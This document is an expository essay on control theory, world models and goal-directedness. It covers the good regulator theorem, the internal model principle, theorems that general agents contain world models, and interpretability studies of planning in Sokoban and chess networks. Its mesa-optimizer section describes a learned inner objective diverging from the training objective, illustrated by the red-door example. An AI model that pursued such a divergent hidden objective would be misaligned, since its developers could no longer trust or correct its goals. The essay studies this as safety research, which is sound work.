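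A more serious problem is that the word "model" means very little here. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, notes that a regulator passing on S unchanged would count as a model of a very complex system. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that even a regulator that always gives the same response satisfies the theorem whenever that response is optimal, although the response carries no information about the system.

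"Good" also has an odd meaning, because regulation is judged by how low the entropy of the outcome is. Harwood repeats an example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F, the temperature of an oven, which is excellent regulation by this measure.

The mathematics also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about S. An ordinary thermostat has none about the weather, because it senses only the temperature of the room, which is the outcome. Conant and Ashby considered such regulators primitive, because they can correct an error only after it occurs. They contrasted two ways in which a cow keeps its blood warm. A centre in its brain raises heat production when the blood cools. But when ice-cold air is driven past the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. Acting on the cause is better when possible.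 It requires some link between cause and response, though an inborn reflex can supply that link without any reasoning.

### When a regulator has to store a model

Wentworth also looked for conditions under which a regulator must contain something that deserves to be called a model. In his version, the regulator sees some data, keeps a summary of it, and later receives a second piece of information that determines which decision it faces. It has to decide optimally using only the summary and the new information, and the summary must be as small as possible.

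Suppose someone reads a barometer in the morning and writes the shortest note that will let them make the best decision later. If they will only have to decide whether to take an umbrella, the note need only contain "yes" or "no". If they may instead be offered a bet on rain at any odds, the note must contain the probability of rain. A bet that is fair at 65% is worth taking if the chance of rain is 70% but not if it is 60%, and some bet separates any other two probabilities in the same way. The shortest note contains nothing besides the probability, so it omits details such as the exact position of the needle.

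Wentworth proves the general version of this. If every difference in what the data imply about the system matters for at least one possible decision, the smallest sufficient summary is equivalent to the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities of the system's states given the data. Such a summary is much closer to the ordinary idea of a model. But the result depends heavily on requiring the smallest summary, because a regulator with ample memory could store the raw barometer reading and interpret it only when a bet came up.

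The theorem also helps explain why a supervisor with a single decision to make can be so simple. If a process only chooses between stopping and continuing, the note may need to contain only one recommendation. A fatigue variable is an even cruder summary and usually not optimal, but the task doesn't require a detailed picture of the problem.

Wentworth handled imperfect information by having the regulator maximise expected utility, and he was not sure whether his argument would work for Conant and Ashby's goal of minimising entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) proves a version that works for that goal. This version repairs a gap in the original theorem but does not by itself set a stricter standard for what counts as a model.

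### The internal model principle

Control engineers have their own result, which Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham published in 1976. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, says informally that a good controller contains a model of the dynamics that generate the signals it has to track. These signals may be a changing set point or, in the standard engineering version, a disturbance to cancel. *The Internal Model Principle*, an introductory explanation, warns that every word of the usual one-sentence version needs qualification.

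In the leaking tank, the leak stayed at 1 unit per step, and the running sum could match it because a sum also stays constant when the error is zero. The regulator's model of the leak is only that it stays constant. If the leak instead grows by 0.01 per step, the sum has to grow at the same rate to match it. The sum grows by 0.1 × error per step, so the error settles at 0.1. A second sum, which adds up the values of the first, can remove this error if its gain is small enough. With no error, the first sum stays constant, so the second grows by the same amount at every step and can match the growing leak. If the leak rises and falls in a daily cycle, the regulator needs a component that oscillates with the same period.

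Once regulation is perfect, the error is zero, so feedback gives the controller no new information and its state changes only by its own internal rule. The outside signal keeps changing, and the controller's action must keep matching it, so the internal rule must move the controller through a sequence of states that corresponds to the sequence outside. Wonham's proof also assumes that the combined system settles down from any starting state and that different states outside lead to different states in the controller. Under these assumptions, the controller's behaviour includes a faithful copy of the outside dynamics.

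In a further version, which concerns robustness, Wonham argues that a regulator must have both error feedback and an internal model if it is to remain perfect under a rich enough range of changes, such as changes in the tank's leak. A regulator without a running sum could hold the tank at its set point if its designer set it to add exactly 1 unit per step plus the proportional correction, but it would fail as soon as the leak changed to 1.1.

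So the number in the tank's regulator counts as a model, but only in the thin sense. Its value corresponds to the size of the leak, and its rule corresponds to the way the leak behaves. The regulator cannot use it to predict the effect of a weaker pump, which is why the regulator failed so badly when the pump weakened. Wonham writes that the principle represents only a primitive "intelligence" and leaves learning and real problem-solving open. The principle also does not apply to regulators that achieve only approximate success, such as the tank's proportional regulator.

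### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Artificial-life researchers have built many simple agents that do their tasks with no apparent model, which seems to contradict the title of Conant and Ashby's paper. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) take a different approach in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proving that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment.

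Their agent has an internal state x, which determines its action. The action changes the environment's state y and produces a sensor reading. The agent's next state depends on its present state and the reading. An observer chooses a good set G of all acceptable combinations of x and y. This covers both a thermostat, where the room's temperature matters, and an animal that regulates its own body.

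A system can start in an acceptable state and later move to an unacceptable one, so the definition of success uses a smaller set. A regulating set R is a non-empty subset of G that is forward-closed, meaning that a system in R is still in R after the next step, and so stays there permanently. An agent is a good regulator if such a set exists.

A toy thermostat shows how this works. At each step the temperature rises by one degree if the heater is on and falls by one if it is off. Temperatures from 19 to 21 degrees are acceptable. The thermostat then reads the new temperature and switches the heater on at 19 or below, switches it off at 21 or above, and leaves it unchanged at 20. The system then cycles through four combinations of heater setting and temperature, which make up R: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20.

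Virgo and colleagues turn R into a belief map:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

This assigns to each state of the agent the set of environment states that R pairs with it. When the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" that the temperature is 19 or 20, and when the heater is off, that it is 20 or 21. These beliefs have to change as a sensible person's would. With the heater on, someone who knew that the temperature was 19 or 20 would expect 20 or 21 next. If the reading is 21, the heater goes off and the belief becomes "20 or 21", which is correct. If the reading is 20, the heater stays on and the belief is again "19 or 20". That belief is vaguer than it could be, but the definition allows an agent to forget information as long as it does not rule out anything that might be true.

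A second map does the same for the agent's goals, giving each state x the environment states that G pairs with it, which here are always 19 to 21 degrees. Virgo and colleagues prove that the agent is a good regulator with respect to G and R if and only if its beliefs update consistently, it has a non-empty belief in at least one state, and its beliefs always imply that its goal is satisfied. The proof mostly translates statements about R and G into statements about beliefs and goals. "The next combination is also in R" means the same as "the new state of the environment fits the agent's new belief", and "R lies inside G" means that every belief implies that the goal is satisfied.

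The proof needs so few assumptions that the theorem covers every regulator that fits the definition, at least for deterministic systems that move in discrete steps. For the same reason, it adds no new fact about what is inside the agent. The agent's beliefs depend on the observer, who decides where the agent ends, what it should achieve and which regulating set to use. If an observer accepts temperatures from 18 to 22, they can use a larger regulating set, in which the heater being on means "18 to 21". The same device then has vaguer beliefs without any physical change. The device's behaviour has to support the interpretation, so the choice is not arbitrary, but more than one interpretation can fit.

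The model can also be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state. By the theorem, it still believes that the door is in one of the states in R, whatever happens. At the other extreme is a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects. The detective's internal state changes with each clue, and the beliefs that the theorem attributes would track the case. Virgo and colleagues describe the detective as more "intertwined" with the environment but offer no measure of this. They reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin with a model, since no model is needed to design a doorstop.

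### The Watt governor

Philosophers have argued over an intermediate case, the governor that James Watt fitted to his steam engines in the eighteenth century. It keeps an engine running at a steady speed when the load and steam pressure vary. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise, and a linkage narrows the steam valve, which slows the engine. When the engine runs too slowly, the arms sink and the valve opens.

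Tim van Gelder (1995), in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?*, compared this device with an imaginary governor that works like a computer program. The program would measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to adjust the valve, make the adjustment and start again. It would need symbols for the speed and for the size of the correction. Watt's governor has no such sequence of steps. Van Gelder described it with an equation for the angle θ of the arms:

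d²θ/dt² = (nω)² · cos θ · sin θ − (g/l) · sin θ − r · dθ/dt

Here ω is the engine's speed, n the gearing between engine and spindle, l the length of the arms, g gravity and r friction. The angle affects the engine's speed through the valve, and at the same time the speed affects the angle. Van Gelder argued that this mutual influence is too close for one quantity to represent the other, and that the equation explains the governor completely without mentioning representation. He also observed that the angle corresponds to the speed only when both are steady. With arms 30 centimetres long, an angle of 45 degrees goes with 65 turns of the spindle per minute and an angle of 60 degrees with 77. While the engine is speeding up or slowing down, the arms lag behind and the angle no longer matches the speed in this way.

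William Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replied that the angle of the arms does stand for the engine's speed. The valve responds to the speed only through the angle, and the arrangement works because the angle carries information about the speed in a form that can move a valve. On this view, something is a representation if another part of the system uses it in place of what it stands for. The lag is a weak objection to Bechtel, because a thermometer just brought in from the cold also needs time to catch up, and its reading still stands for a temperature.

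Bechtel seems right that Watt's governor contains a model in the thin sense, and van Gelder seems right that it contains none in the demanding sense. The angle of the arms corresponds to the engine's speed, and the valve depends on that correspondence. But the angle is only a measurement, like a thermostat's reading, and no part of the governor can predict what would happen to the engine if the valve were half closed. The internal model principle doesn't require more than this measurement here, because the governor does not regulate perfectly. A heavier load needs more steam, but the valve opens wider only if the arms hang lower, which happens only if the engine runs more slowly. The governor therefore leaves a steady error, as proportional feedback does in the tank.

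The governor is less convincing as an argument about minds. Van Gelder proposed it as an alternative to the computer for picturing cognition, but it only holds one variable near one value, whereas a person or a general AI system can pursue goals that nobody had in mind when the system took shape.

### Agents with many goals

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from constant interaction with the world without internal representations. Richens, Abel and colleagues set out to test this idea mathematically in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They asked whether an agent could be competent at a wide range of tasks without having learned how its environment works.

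The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action leads from one state to others with fixed probabilities, the agent can always see the current state, and it can get from any state to any other. The agent's goal may be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The definition doesn't specify how the agent works or how it was trained.

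From the choices of such an agent, an outsider can estimate the probability P of any transition with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The estimate comes from a series of either-or goals. Suppose an outsider wants to know how often a sticky door opens when a robot pushes it. The robot presses a green or red button, then pushes the door ten times. It succeeds if it pressed green and the door opens at most r times, or if it pressed red and the door opens more than r times. If the door opens 30% of the time, the chance of at most two openings is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%. A competent robot therefore presses red when r is 2 and green when r is 3. From this switch, the outsider can infer that the door opens on about three pushes in ten. More pushes give a finer estimate, and the outsider can repeat the procedure for every state and action.

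The guaranteed limit on the error shrinks as the goals get longer. For a transition with a probability of 0.3 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the formula guarantees an error below 0.22 when n is 11, below 0.07 when n is 101 and below 0.022 when n is 1,001. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the limit at n = 101 is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so a competent agent may know almost nothing about rare events.

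Richens and colleagues illustrate ordinary goals of this kind with a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine or fetch an engineer. Suppose the repair has ten steps, and the robot has an even chance of finding an engineer. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the whole repair succeeds 60% of the time, and the robot should try it. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the whole repair succeeds only 35% of the time, and the robot should look for the engineer. For a one-step repair, the difference between 90% and 95% would not affect the decision.

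They also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the very next state doesn't need such a model. It has to know which action gives the best chance of success, but not how good that chance is, and we can't infer anything definite about the probabilities from its choices. This fits the blind regulators in the previous section, which do well without forecasting.

Richens and colleagues trained agents on varying amounts of experience in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the formula gave no guarantee about them. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

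The theorem of Richens and colleagues is much stronger than Conant and Ashby's, because the recovered probabilities have to match the real environment, which rules out a constant response or a doorstop. It is also stricter than the result of Virgo and colleagues, in which an observer may attribute beliefs to anything that regulates. But the model is "in" the agent only in the sense that the agent's choices determine it. An impossibly large table with the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan.

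Later work has extended the result and questioned its premise. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) proves a version for agents that act partly at random, if δ is below one half. Beyond that limit, an agent could toss a fair coin at every either-or goal and reveal nothing. He also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough for agents that don't randomise. An outsider can ask whether the agent would rather bet on several successes in a row or several failures in a row, and the error then shrinks faster as the goals get longer.

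Cifuentes's extension to environments that the agent cannot fully see holds even if the agent can see nothing at all. Such an agent's best strategy for the goals in the proof is to choose between the two buttons and then move at random until the required events have happened. Only the initial choice requires knowledge. The result depends on defining goals by the true state of the world, so that an agent can succeed without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, and that it might fail if speed also counted.

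*World Models in Pieces* (2026) objects to the assumption that an agent is competent everywhere. A real agent may do well on some tasks and badly on others, and one poorly learned transition can ruin a worst-case guarantee even if most of the tasks the agent does well never involve that transition. On this view, an agent models some parts of its environment accurately and others poorly, so the useful question is which tasks its knowledge supports. This seems to describe real systems better than a single accurate world model does, but it limits the theorem more than it refutes it, because competence at long and varied tasks still requires knowledge of whatever those tasks depend on.

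### Whether a model amounts to intelligence

Researchers now use "world model" for many things, including video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that one can view even a policy, a rule for choosing actions, as implicitly containing a model. Because the term is so broad, we learn little about how intelligent a system is by finding a world model in it.

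Alicea and colleagues go further and propose viewing intelligence itself as "embodied non-purposeful good regulation". They reasonably want to avoid reading purposes into systems that merely follow physical laws. But their proposal would make Watt's governor intelligent for holding one speed. Unlike Legg and Hutter's definition, it would not distinguish doing one thing reliably from coping with many situations.

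A regulator almost automatically has a model in the thin sense, such as a running sum or the angle of an arm, and neither of these needs intelligence. Having a model in the demanding sense is a real ability, but the heating computer has one and can only time a boiler. Richens and colleagues also point out that an agent may learn a good model and still perform badly because it makes planning mistakes. A model contributes to intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense only if something uses it.

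The connection is stronger in the other direction, because an agent that can handle long and varied goals must have absorbed a lot of accurate information about its environment. If Brooks's suggestion means that general agents can do without such information, it is wrong. This requirement does not apply to a governing process with one narrow task, since the theorem of Richens and colleagues covers only agents with many possible goals.

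The theorem also applies to the agent as a whole and does not specify which part contains the model. A language model that knows a lot of mathematics may run under a program that only counts its words and stops it at a limit. Together they could satisfy the theorem for many goals even if the program contained none of the knowledge.

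## Goal-directed control with and without search

A program that stops a language model at a word limit controls the model, but nobody would say that the program pursues a goal. Most people would say that a chess program does, and a thermostat is harder to classify. AI safety researchers disagree about what a controller needs, beyond regulation, to count as pursuing a goal. Some require search, while others think it can be enough for the controller to steer events reliably towards an outcome, whatever process it uses.

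### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski distinguishes two processes that people call optimization. A selection process tries many options, gets feedback on each and keeps the best. For example, an engineer might simulate 1,024 wing shapes and build the one with the least drag. A bad shape wastes only computing time, and testing one shape does not change how good the others are.

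Demski's main example of a control process is a heat-seeking missile. Every movement of its fins affects where it can still go, and it cannot return to the start to try another path.

Whether a process searches through options matters when measuring optimization by how small a target the process hits among all the possibilities. Picking the best of 1,024 wing shapes counts as ten bits of optimization, because it amounts to halving the set ten times. A guided missile doesn't choose from a list of flights, so its one flight has to be compared with flights that never happened, and a missile with jammed fins gives a different baseline from one whose fins move at random. If a controller doesn't represent its goal either, an observer has to infer what it is good at achieving.

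Demski looked for one feature that separates selection from control and found exceptions to each candidate. Selection often has better feedback, but a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. In control, earlier choices usually change later ones, but in a row of slot machines with unknown odds, each machine's odds stay the same however often someone plays it. Demski still counts playing them as control because every pull wins or loses real money.

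The learner with a table of past rewards, from the first section, faces the same kind of problem. It does a very small search when it compares the records of a few actions, but every action it tries also counts towards its total reward. Demski's best candidate for the distinction between selection and control was that selection depends only on the final result, while control depends on every result. This did not fully satisfy him, because evolution is clearly selection but looks more like a process in which every result counts.

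A system can combine search and control. A chess program plays one real game, in which every move counts, but it chooses each move by searching through imagined games. We can judge the search by how well its chosen move scores in the program's model, and the controller by what happens on the board. The two judgments can differ if the model is wrong.

Wentworth makes a related point in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021), using the example of choosing a rock from a pile by weight. One can compare the rocks directly on a balance scale, or weigh each rock, enter the masses in a spreadsheet and search the spreadsheet. The spreadsheet method fails if the scale drifts, the data are corrupt or someone picks up the wrong rock at the end. Working directly on the world avoids some of these errors, and many feedback controllers work well even when their designers' model of the system is slightly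 wrong.

### From a bottle cap to a chess program

Demski uses a series of five examples to ask when a controller becomes an agent. This is how they score on the four properties from the first section:

| System | Single location | Represented goal | Model of the process | Comparison of options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | no | no | no | no |
| Thermostat | yes | yes, as a set point | no | no |
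| Plant | no | no | no | no |
| Guided missile | yes | yes | yes, a simple one | no |
| Chess program | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but has no sensors and does not respond to anything. A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it. Demski points out that a more complicated system of this kind, with many sensors and many ways to act, might have no single place where it represents its target.

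Demski puts plants in this group. A plant grows towards light and water and adjusts to the seasons without a central part directing it. In the table, which describes what is inside each system, a plant scores no better than the bottle cap. Demski still considers plants relatively agent-like because he judges them by their effects, and they achieve complicated results in complicated surroundings.

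A guided missile can use a simple model to track its target. Suppose the target is 3 kilometres away and crossing at right angles at 300 metres per second, and the missile flies at 500. The missile must move sideways at 300 metres per second to keep up, which leaves 400 to close the distance. It should therefore aim 37 degrees ahead of the target, and it will hit after 7.5 seconds. If the target turns, the missile repeats the calculation. Like the heating computer in the first section, the missile applies a formula and does not compare options. Demski was not sure that real missiles work like this, but the example only requires that one could.

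The chess program differs from the missile only in the last column, because it considers many moves and evaluates each. The program is clearly agent-like, but Demski thinks systems start to become agent-like before this stage. The missile is good evidence for his view, because it represents its target, predicts where the target will be and keeps adjusting until it arrives. That seems enough for pursuing a single goal. Search is useful when no formula gives the answer, as in most chess positions.

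### A definition that requires search

Demski was responding to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines optimizers more narrowly. Under its definition, a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. The bottle cap is therefore not an optimizer, although the person who designed it was.

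Training a neural network is optimization in this sense, because the learning algorithm searches for weights that give good results. The trained network usually applies what it learned without searching. If the network itself runs a search, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below". The term refers to the whole network, not to a separate agent inside it.

A mesa-optimizer's objective can differ from the one its developers trained it on. Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. The agent might learn to look for doors or for red things, and it would behave the same way in either case until it met a blue door.

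By this definition, the missile is not an optimizer, even though it has a target and a model. Demski objects that the definition leaves out powerful controllers that do not search. Hubinger and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They worried about systems that push the world towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and they assumed that search gives a system enough structure to have one. In a footnote, they admit that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having such an objective.

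Demski's distinction also applies to trained networks, where it separates mesa-searchers from mesa-controllers. Some networks keep improving at a new task after training ends and their weights stop changing. A crude rule could produce this improvement, even if it looks like planning. For example, a network that has to find out which of several pictures earns a reward could adapt to new pictures without planning, by following much the same rule as the learner with a table. A developer who prevented inner search could therefore still end up with a capable mesa-controller. Mesa-searchers and mesa-controllers may also fail in different ways, which a later section discusses.

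### Whether training favours search

Hubinger and colleagues give two main reasons to expect inner search. One concerns variety. Training has a limited amount of optimization to spend, and it must divide that among all the situations a network will meet, while a search at run time can concentrate on the situation at hand. In their simplified model, the optimization available for each situation is

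(P − f(x)) / N + x

P is the total optimization, in bits, that training can supply, and N is the number of situations that need different policies. The network's own search contributes x bits to each situation, and f(x) is how much of P training must use to produce that search.

Suppose P is 1,000 bits and producing a search worth 10 bits uses 200 of them. With 10 situations, a network without search gets 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 bits for each, while a network with search gets 800 ÷ 10 + 10 = 90. With 100 situations, the network without search gets 10 bits for each and the one with search gets 18. The two are equal at 20 situations. These numbers are invented, and Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, but it shows why a greater variety of situations could favour search.

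The other reason is compression. A general method for solving mazes takes less space to write down than a list of every turn in a long maze, so training that favours compact solutions might produce a maze solver even if it uses only one maze. Hubinger and colleagues expected a penalty on running time to have the opposite effect, because it favours working out good responses in advance.

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov objects to the compression argument on the grounds that search takes computation to run. The shortest programs are often extremely slow. For example, one of the shortest sorting programs shuffles a list until it happens to be in order. Human programmers accept slow programs because their own time is expensive. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, instead adjusts the weights of a network whose number of steps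 and amount of memory are already fixed. Computation used for search is unavailable for a better direct response, so training may produce a large collection of heuristics.

Vendrov does not extend his conclusion to control, so training might well produce a network that represents an outcome and steers towards it. He also allows that training might produce search where there are few regularities to exploit, as in randomly generated mazes.

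Vendrov and Wentworth disagree partly about the word "search". Vendrov considers a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates, while Wentworth uses "search" for any general method that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a solution. A person working on a hard problem may evaluate only a few dozen complete solutions and spend most of the time on subproblems and analogies. Wentworth counts that as search, but Vendrov doesn't consider it very search-like. Training could therefore produce a good general problem solver without contradicting Vendrov's claim.

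Reasoning models have also weakened the argument's main premise, because they can vary how much computation they use for an answer. They can try one approach in writing, reject it and try another. Hubinger and colleagues expected inner optimization to be more likely in systems that can store intermediate results.

### A network that learned to plan

The most detailed evidence of planning inside a network comes from studies of DRC, a type of network that learns to play the puzzle game Sokoban by reinforcement learning. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. DRC's designers gave it no model of the game and no planning program, but it has a memory and runs its three layers three times before each move.

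These networks solve more levels when they get extra time before the first move, which suggests planning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) point out that other mechanisms could produce such behaviour, so they examined the network's internal workings. They required evidence that the network forms plans, evaluates their consequences and acts on them.

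Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the network's activations at each square and predict whether, and in which direction, the player would later push a box off it. The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the network had extra time. The researchers then built levels with a short and a long route and altered the activations to favour the long one. Altering the third layer made the player take the long route in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. For routes along which the player pushes a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

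Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how such a network makes its plans. Their network has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers that matches the board. They inspected every channel by hand and found that 59 store planned routes. In one, for example, a high number on a square means the player will push a box on that square to the right.

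To test the labels, they repeatedly erased what selected channels had stored from earlier steps, while still letting those channels respond to the board. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference. Changing the channels for box and player movements made the player take a different move, as intended, in 88.1% of cases.

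Some connections start a plan by marking the first squares of possible routes next to the boxes and targets. Others extend these routes one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a route runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase it. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections that cause this suppression, in a level with two equally good routes, both plans stayed active.

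The network therefore has a partial model in the demanding sense, because its connections encode where a push would move a box. It also compares options, although no single part of it chooses between them. Training penalized each step by 0.1 points, but the path channels contain no measure of a route's length. The network tends to take shorter routes because all routes grow at about the same speed, so a short one connects first. The ant colony in the first section chose a nest in much the same way, when the better nest filled faster.

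Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. This is reasonable, though it depends on how strictly one reads "explicitly represents" in the definition. The network's activations explicitly represent the target squares, but the preference for short routes exists only in how the routes grow.

The mechanism seems fairly general within the game. Taufeeque and colleagues found its main parts in four other training runs. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 board after they made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong. Still, the network was built for one game, in which levels vary and mistakes can have serious consequences. Vendrov also thought search might appear under these conditions. The result shows that ordinary training can produce planning, but not how often it does. Bush and colleagues found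 signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man and in a different type of network, but left open whether general agents learn to plan in general environments.

### Why behaviour can mislead

Demski observes that selection depends on what happens inside a process, which must have options and some way of evaluating them. Control depends only on the process's outside effects, whatever mechanism produces them. We can describe a chess program in both ways. Playing well is evidence of good control, but it does not show whether the program searched or relied on an enormous number of learned responses.

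Hubinger and colleagues likewise treat being an optimizer as a fact about a system's internal structure. An observer can always invent an objective that fits a system's behaviour. A bottle cap, for instance, perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Such an objective tells us as little about internal structure as the theorem in the previous section, under which a doorstop has beliefs.

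Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a separate search program. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues found that the network looks ahead even without that program. When it solves a puzzle, it represents later moves of the solution and uses them to choose the first. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to longer plans and alternative moves.

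Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles that the same network gets wrong. They converted the activations after each of its 15 layers into a choice of move and found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right move but the final output did not. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate.

The look-ahead was working in these cases. Sandmann and colleagues removed one connection that carries information from the third move of the solution back to the first. In 62% of the puzzles, this affected the correct move more than removing all 4,095 other connections of the same kind together did. But the last layers favour safe play, and the solutions usually involve a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the network's activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

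An observer who saw only the moves would probably conclude that the network had failed to find the sacrifice. The preference for safety sometimes helps. On an ordinary set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let the network solve 519 that it had previously failed, but made it fail 129 that it had previously solved. Finding a planner inside a system does not show that the planner controls what the system does.

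### What a goal inside a mind might be

The Sokoban network prefers short routes without storing a score for length, and Leela's preference for safety is spread through its last layers. Neither looks much like a utility function, the usual formal picture of a goal, which assigns a number to every possible state of the world. The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes an alternative, the goal-model, in *On Goal-Models* (2026). It is like a world-model, except that it represents how an agent wants the world to be.

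Ngo describes utility functions as "global but shallow" and goal-models as "local but deep". A utility function can rank any two worlds, but usually by simple features such as how much people consume. A goal-model, such as an architect's idea of a great cathedral, includes how all the parts fit together, but the architect may be unable to say how much better one flawed cathedral is than another. The architect can still move towards the ideal, much as a missile corrects its course without calculating how bad each possible miss would be.

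On this account, the thermostat's set point is about the simplest possible goal-model, and a richer goal does not necessarily require search. The account works less well when an agent has to take risks. The maintenance robot in the previous section had to weigh its chance of completing a repair against its chance of finding an engineer, and it could not make that choice from an image of a working machine alone. An architect with a limited budget may also have to choose between gambles on different cathedrals, although Ngo thinks this is the wrong question to ask an architect.

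Ngo agrees that distant goals need selection. A chief executive can steer a company by constant correction, but a high-school student who wants to become a chief executive must first choose among very different plans. A commenter objected that the student's choice is still control in Demski's sense, because the student can pursue only one career. That seems right about the career, but the student can first compare the plans in imagination, as a chess program compares moves.

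This suggests that selection sets the goals and control carries them out. Ngo suggests that the standards for selection come from another control process. People have ideas of themselves, such as "I'm a good person", and choose goals and plans that keep those ideas true. The outermost process would then be a feedback loop with an identity as its set point. Ngo calls the proposal inchoate, and it doesn't explain how a person acquires one identity rather than another. One reply in the discussion of his essay is that new identities have to fit older ones, and that the oldest come from whatever the brain's chemistry once rewarded.

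## The regress problem and theories of executive control

Ngo's outermost feedback loop keeps a person's choices in line with an identity, but something must have given the person that identity. Any theory that explains intelligent behaviour by an inner controller faces a similar difficulty. Psychologists have struggled with it for decades, because early theories of executive control often just assumed a part of the mind that made the right choices. Later theories describe how such a part might work, and they differ widely in how much intelligence they give it.

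### The regress argument

In the Stroop task, a standard test of executive control, a person sees a colour word printed in a different colour, such as RED in green ink, and has to name the ink colour. Reading is so well practised that "red" comes to mind first, and people answer more slowly than when word and ink match. Explaining a correct answer by an inner executive that noticed the wrong response and suppressed it would explain little, because this executive would have to understand the instructions, recognise that reading was a mistake and choose a remedy, which is almost everything the person did.

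The general argument has four steps:

1. When a system behaves intelligently, a controller inside it has chosen the behaviour.
2. Choosing well is itself intelligent behaviour.
3. So the controller has a further controller inside it, which chose how it would choose.
4. The further controller needs one too, and so on without end.

A brain has a finite number of parts, so one of the two initial assumptions must be false. Either some intelligent behaviour has no controller, or some controllers choose well without being intelligent. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle used this kind of argument against the idea that every intelligent act follows from an earlier act of intelligent thinking.

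Another philosopher, Daniel Dennett, replied in *Brainstorms* (1978) that inner agents are harmless as long as each is stupider than the whole it helps to explain. A theorist can divide a person into parts that each do less than the person, then divide those parts again. Each division leaves less ability to explain, so the series ends with parts that do something as simple as answering yes or no, which a machine can replace. Minsky's B-brain fits this pattern, since it can supervise work that it does not understand. But the theorist has to make the divisions, because a box labelled "planner" explains nothing if it needs all the abilities of a person who plans.

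Dennett's reply also limits what the regress argument can prove. A chess program represents a goal, models the game and compares moves by their expected results, so it is an intelligent controller. Yet it consists of instructions that add two numbers or keep the larger one, and none of them needs a controller that understands chess. The regress argument therefore allows an intelligent controller in the brain, as long as that controller ultimately consists of parts that work without intelligence.

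### Habits and a supervisor

Donald Norman and Tim Shallice published a model in 1986 that is psychology's closest match to the blind regulator and the intelligent controller. It has two systems, which Cooper (2010) describes in *Cognitive Control*. One of them, contention scheduling, handles routine behaviour using schemas, which are learned programs for familiar actions such as filling a kettle or turning at a junction. Each schema has a level of activation, which rises when its usual circumstances occur. Schemas for incompatible actions inhibit one another until one wins.

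The other system, the supervisory attentional system, deals with situations for which habit is not enough. It raises or lowers the activation of schemas rather than carrying out actions itself, and contention scheduling then selects among the schemas.

Suppose a driver who wants to buy milk approaches the junction where she usually turns for home. The schema for turning has an activation of 0.7, and the schema for driving on to the shop has 0.5. If nothing changes these values, she turns and arrives home without the milk. If the supervisory system adds 0.3 to the schema for driving on, its activation rises to 0.8 and she drives on to the shop. This explains why people make such mistakes mostly when they are thinking about something else.

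Contention scheduling is close to the blind end of the range. It selects between actions only by how active their schemas are, much as competing routes in the Sokoban network suppress one another, and does not predict what either action would lead to. Norman and Shallice therefore drop the assumption that a controller chooses routine behaviour.

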